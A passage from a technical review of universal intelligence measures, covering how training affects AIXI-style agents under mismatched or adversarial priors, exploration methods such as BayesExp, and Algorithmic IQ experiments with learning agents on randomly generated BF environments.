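| 20 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Without training, the learner ties for last place with "always left", which cannot learn. After four episodes of training, it scores well above that agent, and after eight it also beats the copier, which picks up the pattern at once but keeps reacting to the exceptions. The learner never overtakes "always right", because no agent can score more than 0.9 on this machine.

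The fixed agent leads on the first machine only by luck. On a second machine, where "left" is correct 90% of the time, "always right" scores 0.1 and "always left" scores 0.9, with or without training. The learner's prior happens to suit this machine, so the learner scores 0.9 throughout. After ten training episodes, the learner scores 0.89 on the first machine and 0.90 on the second, while each fixed agent scores 0.9 on one and 0.1 on the other, which is the pattern Legg and Veness expected.

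The expected score dips at the fifth episode because a learner that switched to "right" after four straight successes for "right" will switch back if the fifth goes to "left", which cuts the lead of "right" to three. More training can therefore lower the expected score of a learner with a bad prior, even though the trend is upwards.

The learner's total loss of reward is finite, as the prediction argument requires. If it plays forever, it earns about 4.1 less reward than "always right", and most of that loss comes in the first four episodes. Solomonoff's bound, with the learner's prior weight in place of 2^(−K(μ)), limits the total squared error to about 3.5. The squared error in the first episode is 0.64, so the learner can make at most five errors of that size.

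A far worse prior takes only a little more training to correct. If the true hypothesis starts with a weight of about one in a million, a mismatch of twenty bits, the learner needs a lead of seven instead of four. It scores 0.69 after ten episodes and 0.90 after twenty. A weight of exactly zero would keep its score at 0.1 permanently, but a universal prior gives every computable hypothesis a positive weight.

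This game makes learning easier because every press reveals the correct button. The learner never has to explore, so the game is a prediction task. If a press revealed only whether that button had given a reward, and the two buttons gave rewards independently, a learner convinced that "left" was better might keep pressing it and never discover whether "right" was better.

### The ceiling on trained scores

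Even after training, an agent cannot score above the maximum of Υ on the test's machine, and that maximum depends on the machine. Some computable environments never give any reward and others always give full reward, so even the best score lies strictly between 0 and 1, as Leike notes in his thesis. An examiner can use Hibbard's construction to push this maximum close to 0 or 1. If the favoured environment never gives any reward and n is 10, even the best possible agent scores less than 0.001. Legg and Veness's claim that powerful agents will score highly on any machine therefore cannot be literally true. It could still be true that, with enough training, such agents come close to the highest score the machine allows.

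An agent can gain at most the difference between its untrained score and the maximum, and how much of this it gains depends on how well it learns. "Always left" has room to improve but gains nothing, because its actions don't depend on its history. The copier makes most of its possible gain in one episode and then stops improving. An AIXI that shares the test's reference machine already has the maximum score, so it can't gain anything. The agents that gain most are strong learners whose prior comes from a different reference machine from the test's. Training moves them up the ranking past weaker agents whose built-in habits happened to suit the test.

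Training can lower the matched AIXI's expected score but cannot raise it. Its prior assumes a single environment from its first action onwards and doesn't mark where training ends and the test begins, so the agent may treat the test as a continuation of training. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.9 to an environment where "right" is always rewarded and 0.1 to one where "left" is always rewarded, matching the test's probabilities. Without training, it presses "right" and its expected score is 0.9. If it gets one training episode and the examiner draws the "left" environment for it, the agent becomes certain that "left" will continue to be rewarded and presses it in the scored episode. This happens one time in ten, so its expected score falls to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82, the same as the copier's.

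A universal prior also contains the compound environment, so longer training should teach AIXI to predict that episodes end and new ones begin. AIXI uses the same reference machine as the test, so its description of the compound environment needs almost no simulator and consists of little more than the loop and the episode length. Until AIXI learns to expect restarts, training can leave it worse off than no training at all. An examiner could shorten that period by sending a distinctive observation at the start of every episode, but the agent would still have to learn what the signal meant. A designer can avoid the problem entirely by building the agent to expect restarts. At each signal, the agent then returns to its prior over environments and keeps only what it has learned about how often each kind occurs.

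## When training leaves a learner's score low

Leike and Hutter don't discuss training in their work on mismatched priors, so any conclusion about trained agents is an inference from their proofs. Training usually helps when the test uses a peculiar universal Turing machine, but if AIXI's own prior is based on one, it can train forever without improving.

### A test built to trap AIXI

Leike and Hutter, like Hibbard, rig a test against AIXI, but they need to know only its first action. That action leads to a reward of 0 forever ("hell"), and any other leads to a reward of 1 forever ("heaven"). This is the earlier choice between two unmarked doors, with the bad door where AIXI is sure to go. The examiner gives this environment a weight of 1 − ε, where ε (epsilon) is any small number, and shares the remaining ε among all the others. With ε = 0.01, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while any agent that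 starts with a different action scores at least 0.99.

Suppose that AIXI first trains on samples from this test, with a restart after each episode. About 99 in every 100 episodes present the same doors. In the first of these, AIXI takes the bad door and earns nothing until the restart. It may repeat the mistake, but with an ordinary prior it is unlikely to do so for long. Its forecasts of its own future reward become accurate with experience, so after enough episodes without reward, it expects almost nothing from taking the same door again. Another opening move is then worth trying, even if it has only a small chance of earning reward. Once AIXI has tried the other door and collected the full reward for an episode, it has learned enough to score close to 0.99.

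The restarts are essential because, in one unbroken session, AIXI would spend all its training in hell and learn nothing about the other door. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* points out that AIXI would even count as having learned to act optimally, since no action in hell is better than any other.

Leike and Hutter also show that an examiner can give any computable policy, even "do nothing", a score within ε of the maximum by choosing a suitable reference machine. This machine gives most of the weight to an environment that punishes every departure from the policy. If the policy is "do nothing", a capable learner allowed restarts would probably discover the punishment and learn to do nothing too. Its score would rise, but the test would be measuring obedience to an arbitrary rule, and training can't correct that flaw in the test.

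### A prior that discourages exploration

The more serious result leaves the test alone and changes AIXI's prior. Choose any computable policy π, such as "always press left". Then define a threatening environment ν (nu) that behaves in two ways:

- While the agent follows π, ν responds exactly as the ordinary universal mixture ξ would.
- From the agent's first departure from π, ν pays nothing, for ever.

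Leike and Hutter combine ν with the ordinary mixture:

ξ′ = ½ · ν + (ε/2) · ξ

Every computable environment keeps some weight through ξ, so ξ′ still qualifies as a universal prior. They call it the dogmatic prior.

AIXI's experience doesn't refute the threat because ν closely imitates the ordinary mixture. A commenter on *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid*, a post on the forum LessWrong, noticed that a cruder threat would fail. If AIXI only starts out convinced that it is in hell, the rewards it receives soon disprove this. Under the dogmatic prior, AIXI also receives ordinary rewards, but ν predicts every one of them.

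Bayes' rule makes this exact. As long as AIXI follows π, both ν and ξ give the same probability to everything that happens, so no evidence favours either. The weight of ν therefore stays at

½ / (½ + ε/2) = 1 / (1 + ε)

For ε = 0.01, AIXI assigns probability 0.99 to getting zero reward if it departs from π, whether it has taken ten steps or ten billion. It assigns probability 0.0099 to getting anything more, and the full reward is 1, so the value of departing is below 0.01. AIXI will therefore follow π whenever it expects π to earn more than 0.01, even if the ordinary part of its prior assigns probability 1 to another action earning the full reward.

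In the two-button game, "right" is correct in 90% of episodes, and each press reveals which button was correct. If AIXI has the dogmatic prior for "always press left", with ε = 0.01, the ordinary part of its prior soon assigns "right" about a 90% chance of being correct. But AIXI still values pressing "right" at only about 0.0099 × 0.9, or 0.009, and pressing "left" at 0.1. Unless it has an extraordinary run of bad luck, it presses "left" in every training episode and in the scored one, so its trained score is 0.1 whether it trains for ten episodes or a million.

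The Bayesian learner with the ten-bit mismatch reached 0.89 in this game after ten episodes. It was mistaken about which button tends to be correct, and every episode gave it evidence about that. The dogmatic AIXI never presses "right", so it gets no evidence against its mistaken belief about what would happen if it did. Restarts don't help either. Any real punishment would end with the episode, but the agent could learn this only by risking the punishment.

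Leike and Hutter give a similar example from sequence prediction. If π predicts every third bit correctly and gets the others wrong, a dogmatic AIXI earns an average reward of 1/3, less than an agent that guesses at random. They add that an AIXI that cares only about the next reward does succeed at sequence prediction. When it can foresee that π is about to make a mistake, following π is worth nothing to it, so the threat doesn't deter it from deviating.

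To bring AIXI's score close to the minimum, Leike and Hutter let π be a policy that does almost as badly as possible on the test's machine. They then make ε small enough to keep AIXI following π for as many steps as matter after discounting. The conclusion is stronger for a test with restarts, where one fixed prior can keep AIXI's trained score near the minimum however long it trains, provided that AIXI chooses its own actions. Some environments give reward whatever the agent does, so even the worst policy receives a little on average. If ε is far enough below that average, AIXI will almost certainly never depart from π.

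### Forced actions and demonstrations

The same construction implies that a single forced action would stop the dogmatic prior from affecting AIXI's choices. Suppose the examiner overrides AIXI for one step, presses "right" and records the press in AIXI's history as its own action. If any reward follows, AIXI can rule out ν, because ν gave that event a probability of zero. If no reward follows, every action is now worth zero in ν, so only the ordinary part of the prior can favor one action over another. Either way, AIXI then acts exactly as if it had started with ξ.

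Watching another agent does not refute the threat. If AIXI keeps pressing "left" while its observations show a second agent pressing "right" and collecting rewards, AIXI has still followed π. ν and ξ therefore give the same probability to everything it has observed, including the other agent's success, and the weight of ν remains 0.99. The threat concerns only what happens when AIXI itself departs from π, so a demonstration refutes it only if the demonstrator's actions enter the history as AIXI's own.

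*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* interprets Hutter's self-optimising theorem to mean that a Bayesian agent may not explore enough by itself, but can learn enough from a history in which another policy explored. For example, if a policy that seeks information and ignores reward runs for long enough before AIXI takes over, AIXI's value comes close to the best possible. Deciding when to switch is difficult, because an agent that doesn't know the true environment can't check whether it has explored enough. A training phase suits this kind of exploration, because the examiner knows the test and training rewards don't count towards the score. However, AIXI won't use the phase that way unprompted, because it maximises reward during training too.

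Whether forced training works can depend on whether the agent predicts its own actions. AIXI predicts only how the environment will respond to them. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study a variant that predicts both. In their example, the environment returns the agent's last action, 0 or 1, as the reward. For a certain uncomputable sequence of imposed actions, the variant never reliably learns this rule, whereas AIXI's own mixture always keeps some weight on the correct environment, whoever chose the actions. No ordinary examiner could produce an uncomputable sequence, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the variant would ever produce this one by itself.

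### Why no fixed amount of training is enough

Legg and Veness's claim that powerful agents will score highly on any machine after training has two possible meanings:

1. For every reference machine, there is an amount of training that is enough.
2. There is an amount of training that is enough for every reference machine.

An examiner who wants to fix the length of the training phase in advance, without restricting the machines, needs the second statement to be true, but it is false even for forced training. A counterexample is a new environment, with the same weight as ν, that delays the threat. It imitates the ordinary mixture for the first T steps, whatever the agent does, and punishes departures from π only after that. Nothing AIXI does, or is forced to do, during those T steps can distinguish the new environment from the ordinary mixture. If training ends at step T, the threat still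 has its weight of 0.99 when the test begins.

A forced departure after step T would remove this threat, so some finite amount of training is enough for this prior. But another prior has a later T. The number one billion takes only about 30 bits to write down, so delaying the threat past a billion steps of training makes its description only a few dozen bits longer.

Leike and Hutter's other bad prior follows the same pattern. It is for an AIXI with two actions, 0 and 1, and a finite lifetime of m steps. Each program on its reference machine begins with m random bits, and each bit decides whether the machine flips the agent's action at the corresponding step. Since every sequence of flips is equally likely, AIXI expects every policy to do equally well, and its behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties. Leike and Hutter note that the result no longer holds if the lifetime increases while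 the machine stays the same. An agent with a longer life could therefore still be acting after the random flips end, but for any given lifetime there is a machine whose random flips cover every step.

The second statement fails even with an ordinary prior, because the test can be hard to search. In Legg's "needle in a haystack" example, where only one button among N is good, each extra bit needed to name the button doubles the length of the search. The table compares this increase with the extra error that the same number of bits can cause in pure prediction, according to Solomonoff's bound.

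| Bits to name the button | Buttons | Average wrong presses | Largest added squared error in prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | about 512 | 3.5 |
| 20 | about 1 million | about 524,000 | 6.9 |
| 30 | about 1 billion | about 537 million | 10.4 |

However long the training phase is, an examiner can include a hundred times as many buttons as the agent will have time to press. AIXI then has about a 1% chance of finding the right button before scoring begins, although an agent that happened to start with that button would earn almost the full reward. Legg concludes that fast learning can be guaranteed only for particular classes of environments, and that researchers had proved such guarantees only in very simple settings.

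Outside help can make the loss grow far more slowly. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) presents a Bayesian agent that sometimes hands control to a mentor, either a person or a trusted program. At step t, a random hand-over begins with probability t^(−1/3), which is one in ten at step 1,000 and one in a hundred at step 1,000,000. The mentor's actions enter the agent's history as the agent's own, as the argument about the dogmatic prior requires. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually matches or beats its best mentor at almost every step. The number of exceptions in the first T steps grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3).

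Ebtekar and Cohen's bound depends on the agent's prior weight for the true environment only through its logarithm. For a given T, each extra bit of mismatch therefore adds a fixed amount to the bound, whereas in the button example it doubles the search. The guarantee still depends on how good the mentors are, so if none of them knows the good button, the agent may never find it. Because Ebtekar and Cohen wanted a safe agent, they also gave it a prior that allows for large losses, which makes it reluctant to try anything its mentors haven't tried.

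### The search for natural machines

One objection is that nobody would build an agent with a dogmatic prior. Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural, but they could not find a definition of "natural" that excludes those machines. One candidate definition requires short compilers, where a compiler is a program that lets one machine run another's programs. The compiler's length is the constant in the invariance theorem. If the ordinary machine and the bad machine can each simulate the other with a short compiler, one might hope that the bad one has little room for hidden bias.

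The table gives Leike and Hutter's upper limits on these lengths for their two priors. The third row, for the Gödel prior, comes from Leike's thesis. K(U) is the length of the shortest program that implements the ordinary machine U on U itself.

| Prior | Bits to run the bad machine on the ordinary one | Bits to run the ordinary machine on the bad one |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference (all actions look equal for m steps) | K(U) + K(m) + constant | m |
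| Dogmatic (threat against leaving π) | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + constant | −log₂ ε, rounded up |
| Gödel (no action passes verification) | K(U) + K(arithmetic) + constant | 0 |

A limit on compiler length would exclude the indifference prior in any long test, because its machine needs a million extra bits in front of every ordinary program to scramble a million steps. The dogmatic prior needs only seven bits for ε = 0.01 and twenty for ε = 0.000001. In pure prediction, seven extra bits add at most 2.4 to the total squared error, so a dogmatic AIXI can predict its own experience almost as well as an ordinary one and still never press the better button. Even a limit of three bits would only weaken the threat, since ε could be as low as 1/8 and AIXI would still follow any policy that it expected to earn more than that.

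The Gödel prior causes no loss in the last column, because its machine runs every ordinary program unchanged. It does affect AIXItl, a computable relative of AIXI that runs only programs that it has proved never overstate their own value. The prior's machine includes a check whose outcome standard arithmetic can't settle, so AIXItl can't complete any of its proofs and never acts. Training can't change this, because AIXItl looks for the proofs before its first step.

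Any limit on compiler length also has to be relative to some machine that everybody accepts as ordinary, so someone still has to choose a machine. Genewein and colleagues argue that the universal prior is not arbitrary, because algorithmic information theory provides a mathematical reason to favour simple environments. Their argument supports giving longer programs exponentially less weight, but the dogmatic prior also does this on its own machine, so this rule can't exclude it.

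If researchers did agree on an ordinary machine, limiting compilers to, say, 100 bits would leave only finitely many machines. If each of them needs only a finite amount of training, the largest of those amounts is enough for all of them, and the second reading of Legg and Veness's claim becomes true. This condition fails for AIXI when it chooses its own actions, as the dogmatic prior shows. It holds for agents that are sure to keep exploring, but they could need an absurd amount of training. If 100 bits are available just to specify one button, an agent that presses a billion buttons a second would need about 20 trillion years on average to find it.

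### Adding exploration

AIXI can stop exploring too early even with an ordinary prior. Laurent Orseau proved this for every universal prior and called it the "good enough effect". In his example, one action gives a reward of 1/2 each time and another leads through a long stretch without reward. AIXI eventually stops trying the unrewarded route. If the environment then changes so that this route leads to a reward of 1, AIXI doesn't discover the change, and it falls short of the best possible value by 1/2 at every later step. A test with a fixed distribution doesn't change in this way, but AIXI may still settle on an adequate plan before it finds the best one.

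Recent papers disagree about whether AIXI always learns to behave optimally. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) states that it eventually does so in any environment to which its prior gives some weight, but Orseau's theorem contradicts this. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) correctly states that researchers once conjectured that AIXI would converge to optimal behaviour in every computable environment, but that a bad universal prior can prevent this and adding exploration can help.

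The main proposal of this kind is BayesExp, by Tor Lattimore. As *AIXIjs* (2017) describes it, the agent normally acts like AIXI but also tracks how much it could learn by seeking information instead. When that amount exceeds a threshold, it ignores reward and seeks information for a full effective horizon, which is roughly how far ahead rewards still matter under its discounting. It needs this long because an unfamiliar route may give reward only at the end. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) explains that the threshold falls towards zero over time, so the agent keeps looking for smaller and smaller gaps in its knowledge. These periods of exploration still become rarer, because a prior with finite entropy leaves only a finite amount to learn, as *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) points out.

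Lattimore proved that BayesExp's average shortfall goes to zero in every computable environment, whatever universal prior it starts with, provided that its horizon grows more slowly than time. The dogmatic prior therefore can't keep it performing badly forever. Leike and Hutter object that BayesExp has to take actions that it knows will probably lose it a lot of reward or be dangerous, and that it may fall into traps. Restarts answer much of this objection, because a trap in training can ruin at most the rest of one episode. But the theorem gives no guarantee for any finite number of steps, so BayesExp could still do badly after a training phase of any fixed length.

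Thompson sampling also escapes the dogmatic prior, and the time this takes can be estimated from ε. With ε = 0.01, the agent draws the threatening environment and obeys π in about 99 of every 100 draws. In the remaining draw it picks another environment, and in the two-button game it will then usually press "right". With ε = 0.000001, it takes about a million draws to pick another environment.

The choice of exploration reward also matters. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with an alarm that may or may not ring one day. At the start, the agent chooses permanently between two modes, inspection and play. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring. In play, a display responds to the agent's button presses with partly random digits and colours, following a rule the agent already knows. Only inspection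 provides evidence that the agent can't get in the other mode. Yet several standard exploration rewards, including bonuses for rare observations and for surprising ones, favour play because the display never stops producing variety. Some rewards for information gain also have optimal policies that gather inferior evidence. Rewarding total information gain without discounting avoids the problem when there are finitely many possible worlds, but a universal prior covers infinitely many. BayesExp's guarantee still holds, but a designer who replaces its measure of information with a more convenient bonus might lose that guarantee.

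Another remedy is to exclude permanent traps from the agent's hypotheses, as with the agent that considers only tests with restarts. Hutter proved that this also works for ergodic environments with finitely many states, where the agent can always get back to any earlier situation. The agent's horizon must again keep growing, because *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* notes that a dogmatic prior can still lock in an agent with a bounded horizon. An ergodic environment may punish the agent for longer than it looks ahead, which affects the agent's choices just as a permanent punishment would.

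## Experiments with learning agents on randomly generated environments

The theorems about training mostly concern agents that nobody can build, and they rarely give a usable number of training episodes. Legg and Veness's Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ) is a practical test that runs ordinary learning programs in environments sampled from a universal machine. Ondřej Vadinský and his students at the University of Economics in Prague later repeated and extended the experiments. The experiments show how much a score depends on an agent's learning time and on how well its designer has tuned it, but they don't directly test the claim about training.

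### How AIQ generates an environment

A program in BF works on a row of memory cells, called a tape. Its instructions move along the tape, add or subtract 1, read, write, and repeat a loop until a cell reaches zero. Legg and Veness chose BF partly because its programs are easy to sample by drawing random symbols until one ends the program. They added an instruction that writes a random symbol, so that environments can involve chance.

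At each step, the program reads the agent's latest action from an input tape, which also holds earlier actions. The first symbol the program writes becomes the reward, on a scale from −100 to +100, and the next becomes the observation. In the standard version, each cell holds a number from 0 to 4, and the agent has five actions. *Using Semantic Analysis to Improve Environments in the AIQ Test* (Vadinský, 2018) gives the example of a very short program, `,+.#`, which reads the action, adds 1 and writes the result as the reward. Action 3 produces a 4, the highest symbol, and earns +100, while action 4 wraps round to 0 and earns −100.

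The test discards any program that needs more than 1,000 computation steps to answer an action. About 90% of programs stay within the limit. The test also discards programs that lack instructions to read or write, and deletes pairs of instructions that cancel out, such as `+-`.

Another random bit decides whether to reverse the sign of every reward. In the reversed version of the example, action 4 earns +100 and action 3 earns −100. An agent that ignores its rewards, such as one that acts at random, behaves the same way in both versions. Because the versions are equally likely, the two totals cancel and the agent scores zero on average. This prevents a fixed habit from scoring well by luck, as "always right" did in the two-button game.

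Because of the reversal, an agent's first action in a new program has an expected reward of zero, whatever it has learned from earlier programs. But training could still teach it how rewards tend to depend on actions. If it knew that a program adds some constant to the action, with or without the reversal, it could identify the best action in two tries instead of having to try all five actions.

### The effect of episode length on the ranking

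An AIQ score is the average reward per step, averaged over the sampled programs. Legg and Veness compared six kinds of agent:

- Random picks every action at random.
- Freq tracks the average reward of each action and usually picks the best, but ignores observations.
- Q(0) is basic Q-learning, which estimates the future reward that each action leads to after each observation.
- Q(λ) also passes credit back to earlier actions.
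- HLQ(λ) is a version of Q(λ) that adjusts its own learning rate.
- MC-AIXI is a computable approximation of AIXI, which Veness had developed with Silver and other colleagues. It learns to predict the environment from recent history and plans by simulating possible futures.

Each test used 10,000 sampled programs, except those of MC-AIXI, which needs far more computing time. Episodes lasted from 1,000 to 100,000 steps. Random scored zero, and the other scores that Legg and Veness plotted lie between about 35 and 60.

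In the longest episodes, the agents ranked in the order listed, from Random (lowest) to MC-AIXI (highest). In shorter episodes, every agent scored lower and MC-AIXI lost its lead, but the other agents stayed in the same order. Legg and Veness concluded that MC-AIXI's complex model was slow to learn but the most powerful in the end. They tried and failed to modify MC-AIXI to do equally well in short episodes.

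A made-up example shows how episode length can reverse a ranking. Suppose a fast learner earns nothing for 100 steps and then averages 55 per step, while a slow learner earns nothing for 1,000 steps and then averages 60. For the last column, suppose also that training on other programs cuts the slow learner's unproductive period to 100 steps.

| Steps per episode | Fast learner | Slow learner | Slow learner after training |
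|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49.5 | 0 | 54.0 |
| 10,000 | 54.5 | 54.0 | 59.4 |
| 100,000 | 54.9 | 59.4 | 59.9 |

Training of this kind would matter most in short episodes, where it would move the slow learner from last place to first. In the longest episodes it would raise the agent's score by only half a point, because the agent already has enough time to learn each program from scratch.

MC-AIXI's score also depended on its resources. In episodes of 50,000 steps, simulating more futures consistently raised the score. Letting the model use more of the recent history seemed to stop helping beyond a depth of 8, although Legg and Veness suspected that greater depth might help in longer episodes.

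### Tuning as hidden training

Before comparing the agents, Legg and Veness tried many settings for each one except Random, such as how quickly an agent learns and how often it tries a random action, and reported the best results. This search is a form of training in which the designer does the learning, because the chosen settings reflect what worked on other programs from the same distribution. It also takes a lot of experience, since a single score from 10,000 episodes of 100,000 steps requires a billion interactions, and the designer needs a score for every combination of settings.

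Vadinský (2016), in *Towards an Artificially Intelligent System*, tested MC-AIXI with 840 combinations of settings on the standard machine. In episodes of 100,000 steps, the average score was 47.5. The best group averaged 51.9; its agents planned two to five steps ahead, explored less over time, and used a history depth of 8. The worst group averaged 26.8; its agents planned only one step ahead, explored at a constant rate, and used a history depth of 16 or 32. The gap of 25 points is as wide as the range in which Legg and Veness plotted their learning agents. Choosing one of 840 combinations gives the agent less than ten bits of information, so even a little knowledge of the test can raise an agent's score a lot.

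The time available for learning had a smaller but still large effect. Over all 840 combinations, the average score rose from 35.1 in episodes of 1,000 steps to 47.5 in episodes of 100,000.

Vadinský's best scores for the four simpler learners came within 1.4 points of the original scores at every episode length. His best score for MC-AIXI was 3.5 points higher than the original in episodes of 1,000 steps, but 4.3 points lower in episodes of 100,000. The original settings are unknown, so Legg and Veness may have found better ones for long episodes.

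Vadinský also ran the same five settings of each agent on versions of the machine with 2, 5, 10 and 20 symbols, which changes the number of actions. Legg and Veness had found qualitatively the same results on all these versions, but in the replication the order of the agents changed. Scores fell as the number of actions grew for every agent except Freq, and MC-AIXI's fell especially far. Vadinský suggests that the settings may have been too finely tuned to the five-symbol version. If so, this is a case of designer training that fails to transfer to a slightly different machine. But more actions may also simply take longer to learn, as Legg and Veness observed. Tuning the agents again on the 20-symbol version would help separate the two explanations.

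Changing the number of observation cells made little difference to any agent except MC-AIXI. In the published replication, *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*, Vadinský (2018) judges the test reliable overall but sensitive to its settings and dependent on its reference machine.

### What the random programs contain

What an agent could learn from training samples depends on which programs are generated. Legg and Veness generated 200,000 programs and found that almost 40% had ten symbols or fewer. They thought programs with fewer than five symbols were uninteresting, and they couldn't understand many of those with about 30.

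In a semantic analysis, Vadinský sorted another 200,000 programs by what they do. In about 34%, the reward depends trivially on the agent's action, as in `,+.#`. Freq can master these programs without using observations, which may be one reason the more sophisticated agents don't lead by more. In at most about half of the programs, a particular action can set off a more complicated process.

In about 17% of programs, the reward is random whatever the agent does. Every agent averages zero on these, so no agent can score above about 83, however it trains. Vadinský added a filter that reduced the share of these programs to 4%. In episodes of 100,000 steps, the same agents then scored 8.7 points higher on average. Most of the increase comes from having fewer programs with random rewards. An agent that scores 55 when its actions affect the reward in 83% of programs would score about 64 if they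 did in 96%.

AIQ scores also depend more on performance in easy environments than in hard ones. Štipl's *Analýza obtížnosti prostředí v testu algoritmického IQ* (2026) tested 14 agents in 5,715 environments and estimated each environment's difficulty from the length and running time of a program that solves it. About 70% of the AIQ score came from environments easier than the median. Štipl proposed a score that gives equal weight to each of the 13 difficulty levels found in the sample. This score distinguished the agents significantly better than AIQ did, but only with one of the two programming languages used to search for solutions.

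Another remedy is to exclude very short programs. According to Vadinský's *An Analysis of the Presumptions of Intelligent Behaviour of Computer Systems*, a minimum length makes the test harder and its results less dependent on the reference machine. But this doesn't address the complaint of Thorisson and colleagues (2015) that BF can't easily generate complex, structured environments. If the sampled programs share little structure, even an excellent learner will gain little from training on them.

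Experience in other environments may not help an agent. Legg and Veness describe a related experiment in which people did no better than a simple Q-learning program in small, randomly generated environments. Legg and Veness suspect that the random patterns suited the algorithm better. The people had a lifetime of training, but in a world with very different patterns.

### Deep reinforcement learning agents

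Later studies added agents that learn with neural networks. Vadinský and Zeman (2024), in *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, compared Q-learning with two such agents, Vanilla Policy Gradient (VPG) and Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO). Both directly adjust their behaviour in whichever direction seems to increase reward. Given enough time, their best scores were comparable to Q-learning's. The differences were large in short runs, where VPG and PPO started from lower scores than Q-learning and PPO improved faster than VPG. xvado00 (2023), in *Policy Optimisation Agents Module for the AIQ Test*, reports numerical errors in the software that noticeably reduced both agents' performance when they updated their networks every ten steps.

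In a 2024 thesis, *Vyhodnocení agentů hlubokého Q-učení pomocí testu algoritmického IQ*, Dvořák tested two deep Q-learning agents, which replace Q-learning's table of estimates with a neural network. Dvořák chose their settings with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly selects the most successful candidates and varies them. This automates the designer's training of the agents, but the resulting settings were significantly better than previously published ones for only one of the two. Neither agent differed significantly from ordinary Q-learning.

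These results don't show that neural networks are poor general learners, because deep Q-learning is designed for environments with too many situations to list in a table, and a standard AIQ program sends only one of five observations at a time. The test also gives an agent little chance to use what a network can learn from training on many tasks.

### Carrying memory between programs

The papers by Legg and Veness and by Vadinský don't report any experiment in which an agent keeps its memory from one sampled program to the next, and the abstracts of the later theses don't mention one. The papers also don't describe a test on a universal machine unrelated to BF. Legg and Veness call BF "the first and only reference machine that we tried", and Vadinský varied its settings and filtered its programs. The AIQ results therefore neither confirm nor refute the claim that training makes strong agents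 score highly on any machine.

Leaving an agent's memory intact between programs could make it perform worse. Suppose Freq spends a long episode in `,+.#` and chooses action 3 about 90,000 times, for an average reward of 100. If the next program is the reversed version, action 3 now earns −100. Freq would have to choose it at least 30,000 more times before its average fell to 50, the level of the next-best action in the first program. MC-AIXI might have a similar problem, because its model counts what has followed each short stretch of history and would carry those counts into a program where they no longer apply. An agent gains from training across programs only if it can separate what they have in common from the details of the last one.

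A version of AIQ with training would also have to give up two methods that Legg and Veness used to save computing time. First, they ran each program twice, once with the rewards reversed. An agent with a memory could learn that every second program is the opposite of the one before, which would help it only in this test. Second, their sampler concentrates on the types of program where scores vary most. For one agent, this cut the share of programs with ten symbols or fewer from almost 40% to 20%. The sampler corrects for this when it calculates the average, so the final score stays accurate, but an agent that trained on these programs would still learn the wrong frequencies for each type. An examiner would have to draw the training programs directly from the test's distribution and choose the sign of the rewards independently each time.

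## Experiments with neural networks trained on sampled tasks

Agents in the AIQ experiments start every program from scratch. Research on meta-learning, or learning to learn, comes closer to the training phase that Legg and Veness had in mind. Researchers train a neural network on up to millions of tasks from one source, then measure how well it handles new tasks from that source. There is much more evidence on prediction than on action.

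### Learning in the weights and in the memory

In memory-based meta-learning, researchers repeat three steps:

1. Draw a task at random.
2. Generate a sequence of data from it.
3. Adjust the network's weights (the numbers that determine what it computes) so that it predicts that sequence slightly better.

The weights stay fixed after training. The network can still adapt to a new task, but only through its memory of the current sequence. A recurrent network, such as an LSTM, passes a stored state from each step to the next. A Transformer, the design behind most language models, processes the earlier steps of the sequence directly.

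This combines the two protocols for handling memory between environments. The network's memory starts empty in each task, as it would under a reset, but its weights retain what earlier tasks had in common. Because the weights are fixed during scoring, the average result estimates a trained score like Υ_m, but it measures prediction rather than reward. AIXI would store its training in its history instead. It also starts with a universal prior, which an untrained network lacks.

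### Why log loss leads to the test's prior

The usual training objective is log loss. A network that gives probability p to the symbol that comes next has a loss of −log₂ p bits, so the loss is one bit when p is 1/2 and three bits when p is 1/8.

Suppose three-quarters of the training sequences come from bent coins that land heads 90% of the time, and the rest from fair coins. The first toss is heads in 80% of the sequences, so a network gets the lowest average loss on that toss by giving heads a probability of 0.80. The second toss is heads 84% of the time when the first is heads and 65% of the time when the first is tails, so the best network then moves to 0.84 or 0.65. A predictor that starts out 75% sure that the coin is bent and updates by Bayes' rule gives the same probabilities. Nobody has to program the rule or the 75% into the network, because both are implicit in the frequencies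 of the training data.

The same holds for any collection of tasks. Let ξ be the Bayesian mixture of the tasks, each weighted by how often it comes up. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, split the average loss of a predictor ρ into two parts:

average log loss of ρ = H(ξ) + D(ξ‖ρ)

H(ξ) is the randomness that no predictor can remove. D(ξ‖ρ), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far ρ's predictions are from those of the mixture ξ, and is zero only when the two agree. Reducing the loss therefore means moving ρ towards ξ. If the tasks are random programs on a universal machine, ξ is Solomonoff's predictor for that machine, and training pushes the network towards the machine's prior.

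The argument assumes that the network can represent ξ, that training finds the right weights, and that there is enough data. Unlike the Bayesian argument for AIXI, it doesn't require the learner to start with a universal prior.

### Early tests on small tasks

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind, including Legg, tested the theory on tasks with known optimal solutions (*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, 2020). They trained LSTMs on ten prediction tasks and four two-lever bandit tasks, all with 20-step episodes. In a typical prediction task, the network saw draws from a distribution with unknown probabilities and had to forecast the next draw. In the bandit tasks, it chose levers and was trained to maximize reward instead of minimizing log loss.

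The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the optimal Bayesian solutions. In the prediction tasks, their probabilities were virtually indistinguishable from the exact ones. In the bandit tasks, several policies can be equally good, so the researchers compared rewards and found very little difference. Separate training runs started out differently but converged on the same behaviour.

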